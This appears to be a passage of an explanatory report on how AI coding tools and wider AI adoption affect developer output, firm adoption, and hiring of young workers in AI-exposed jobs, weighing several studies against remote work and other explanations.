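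The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the order. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at April's level of use. Two stricter methods gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, but the researchers think these methods underestimate a gain that grows with practice.

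The company had no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues consider its results closer to an upper bound than an average. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Organisations that rely mostly on old software may therefore gain much less.

The extra code also doubled each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, but this crude measure of quality would miss many faults.

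Cost was not much of a barrier. Spending on the main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, but $856 is only about 9% of a $10,000 monthly salary. The number of people submitting code also grew, even as output per person rose. Total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 and pull requests per active developer by a factor of 2.09, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. Some may have been managers who had previously written little code.

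More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, MIT Sloan reported in September. If customers don't get much more software, employers have less reason to expect higher revenue or to reorganise their staff around the new tools.

Outside software, adoption is still limited. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The share was 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, both from the same question. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of firms would use AI by early 2031. This is not a forecast, because adoption could easily speed up as firms copy their competitors.

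The survey counts any use of AI, and it gives a firm with five employees the same weight as one with 50,000. The share of workers who use AI is higher than the share of firms that do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites studies that put use among American workers at close to half. That includes people who only ask a chatbot to improve an email, which is unlikely to change how many people their employer hires.

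### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms, to look for effects on employment. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They split occupations into five groups ranked by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work language models could affect.

There were no widespread job losses in the sample. Employment rose by about 6% overall from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

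Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. It was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

The gap among young workers was 15% in the July 2025 data and has widened since. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, but young people did not leave those jobs at a higher rate.

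A general hiring freeze could produce a similar pattern without any AI, because the number of young workers depends heavily on recent hiring. Suppose 40 of a group of 100 young workers resign or age out of the group each year, and employers normally hire 40 to replace them. If hiring falls by a fifth, the group shrinks by 8% in a year. A group of 100 older workers that loses and replaces only ten a year would shrink by 2%. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had cut hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI by more than this effect would explain.

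Vacancies show a different pattern by age. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that the credit insurer Coface and a research group that tracks threatened occupations analysed French job advertisements up to the third quarter of 2026. For every ten extra points of exposure to AI, growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's launch was 12.4% lower than for other jobs in the same sector. The shortfall was 14% for jobs requiring less than a year's experience and 16% for those requiring more than four years, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall shortfall was 10.8% in Germany and 10.2% in Sweden.

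The two studies are compatible if employers have advertised fewer jobs at every level while their experienced staff stayed. In that case payroll records would show the effect on older workers later, as people retired or left. The results could also differ because the studies cover different countries. Neither study shows that AI was the cause.

The best evidence that AI plays some part comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of requests to Claude to separate occupations where people mostly have AI do a task for them from those where they mostly work on the task with AI. Employment of young people fell where handing tasks to AI was common, while employment was flat or rising where working with it was common, especially for experienced workers. A general slump in office jobs would not obviously produce that difference.

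### Remote work and other explanations

Young people's difficulties may have more to do with remote work than with AI. Beginners are harder to train and supervise over video calls, so companies with remote staff may prefer experienced workers. The occupations that are easiest to do remotely are also largely those where AI could do the most. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom, so in a study that looks only at AI, the effect of remote work can look like an effect of AI.

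Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they analysed each factor alone, high exposure to it predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires that went to junior staff by 2025. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

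The Stanford team got a different result when it used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. The shortfall for young workers in the most exposed occupations, compared with the least exposed, fell only from 18 to 15 percentage points. But the studies measure different things. A company that hires fewer people at every level will employ fewer young workers even if the junior share of its hires stays the same. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, before much of the recent widening, and they do not rule out large effects of AI on employment.

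Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the shortfall fell from 18 points to about nine. Adjusting for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates as well brought it to eight points, with a 95% range from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point gain. If graduate jobs weakened for reasons other than AI, the education adjustment correctly removes that influence. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect.

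The timing suggests that the decline in junior hiring began for reasons that predate AI. The economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026), that the decline seemed to start about six months before ChatGPT's release. A Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, found patterns consistent with an immediate fall in hiring after the release, but also some earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic. Few firms were using AI in 2023, so an immediate effect would have to come mostly from employers leaving jobs unfilled because they expected AI to do them soon.

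Expectations can't explain a decline that began before ChatGPT. But a one-off shift to remote work doesn't easily explain why the gap kept growing until mid-2026. The two causes may well have overlapped, with remote work more important at first and AI later. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much each contributed.

Unemployment figures give even less support to the idea that AI is already causing mass job losses. In 2026 Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that unemployment among new graduates could reach its highest level in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked the national household survey for June, July and August. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The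 rate was almost two percentage points higher when they included people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed, but they still found no significant increase.

This does not contradict the payroll data. A graduate who wanted to write software but works in a shop is employed, and growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline among 22- to 25-year-olds. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures for the second quarter, when unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% but 42% were underemployed, which usually means working in a job that doesn't require a degree. High underemployment is not in itself evidence of AI's effects, since many graduates were underemployed before ChatGPT.

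Hiring has remained weak in the latest data. Wiener Zeitung's *Arbeitsmarkt wird für Berufseinsteiger:innen immer härter* reports on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, an American research organisation, which found 1.5 million fewer positions in knowledge-intensive occupations in August 2026 than past patterns predicted. The value produced by the IT sector was 29% higher in the second quarter than in the same period of 2023. We would expect higher output with less hiring if AI were replacing new staff. But the estimated shortfall in positions depends on the years used for comparison, and it will be too high if those years included a hiring boom.

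Employers' hiring plans don't help much with forecasting. *The Capability Transfer* reports that American employers surveyed in the autumn planned to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring they planned to hire 5.6% more.

### Unreleased models and employers' warning

A model that only its developer can run has little direct effect on jobs elsewhere. An insurer, for example, can't use it to replace trainees. The developer and any approved partners may change their own hiring, but they employ a tiny share of all workers. A private model affects other employers mainly through their expectations, if reports about it persuade them to postpone hiring.

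Even so, a short release lag reduces the time others have to prepare. Suppose a company finishes a model that can process insurance claims, keeps it secret for two months and then sells it. If the fastest insurers need three months to start using it, their staff and slower competitors have three months' notice. They would have had five months if the company had announced the model's abilities as soon as training finished.

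When a new model goes on sale, everyone can get it immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the early internet, which many people tried at work or at a friend's house years before they paid for it at home. They think instant access has made adoption only slightly faster, but it forces people to decide much sooner whether to use each new ability.

Two months matter much less to someone choosing a degree. A student who starts a three-year course in 2027 will graduate in 2030, after both dates in the second row of the projection but well before 2034. Uncertainty about the pace of progress matters far more to that student than anything companies are hiding.

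### If capability stopped rising today

Jobs could keep changing for years even if models stopped improving. In July 2026, 78% of American firms did not report using AI. The software company's developers kept increasing their output for at least nine months after they started using AI, although He and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of practice from that of newer models.

Employers also tend to reduce staff slowly. Aurélien Duthoit of Coface told IT-Online that the first adjustments can happen quietly, when a company delays a recruitment decision or doesn't replace someone who leaves. Suppose a firm decides it needs 80 junior staff instead of 100, and 10% of them leave each year. If it stops hiring and dismisses nobody, it will reach 80 in about two years. Applicants would notice the change immediately, but payroll figures wouldn't show all of it until then.

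A halt in AI progress would still limit how far jobs could change. More employers would use AI for the tasks it already does well, and better products would make it useful for some others. But people would keep doing most of the work that today's agents fail at too often or that takes too long to check.
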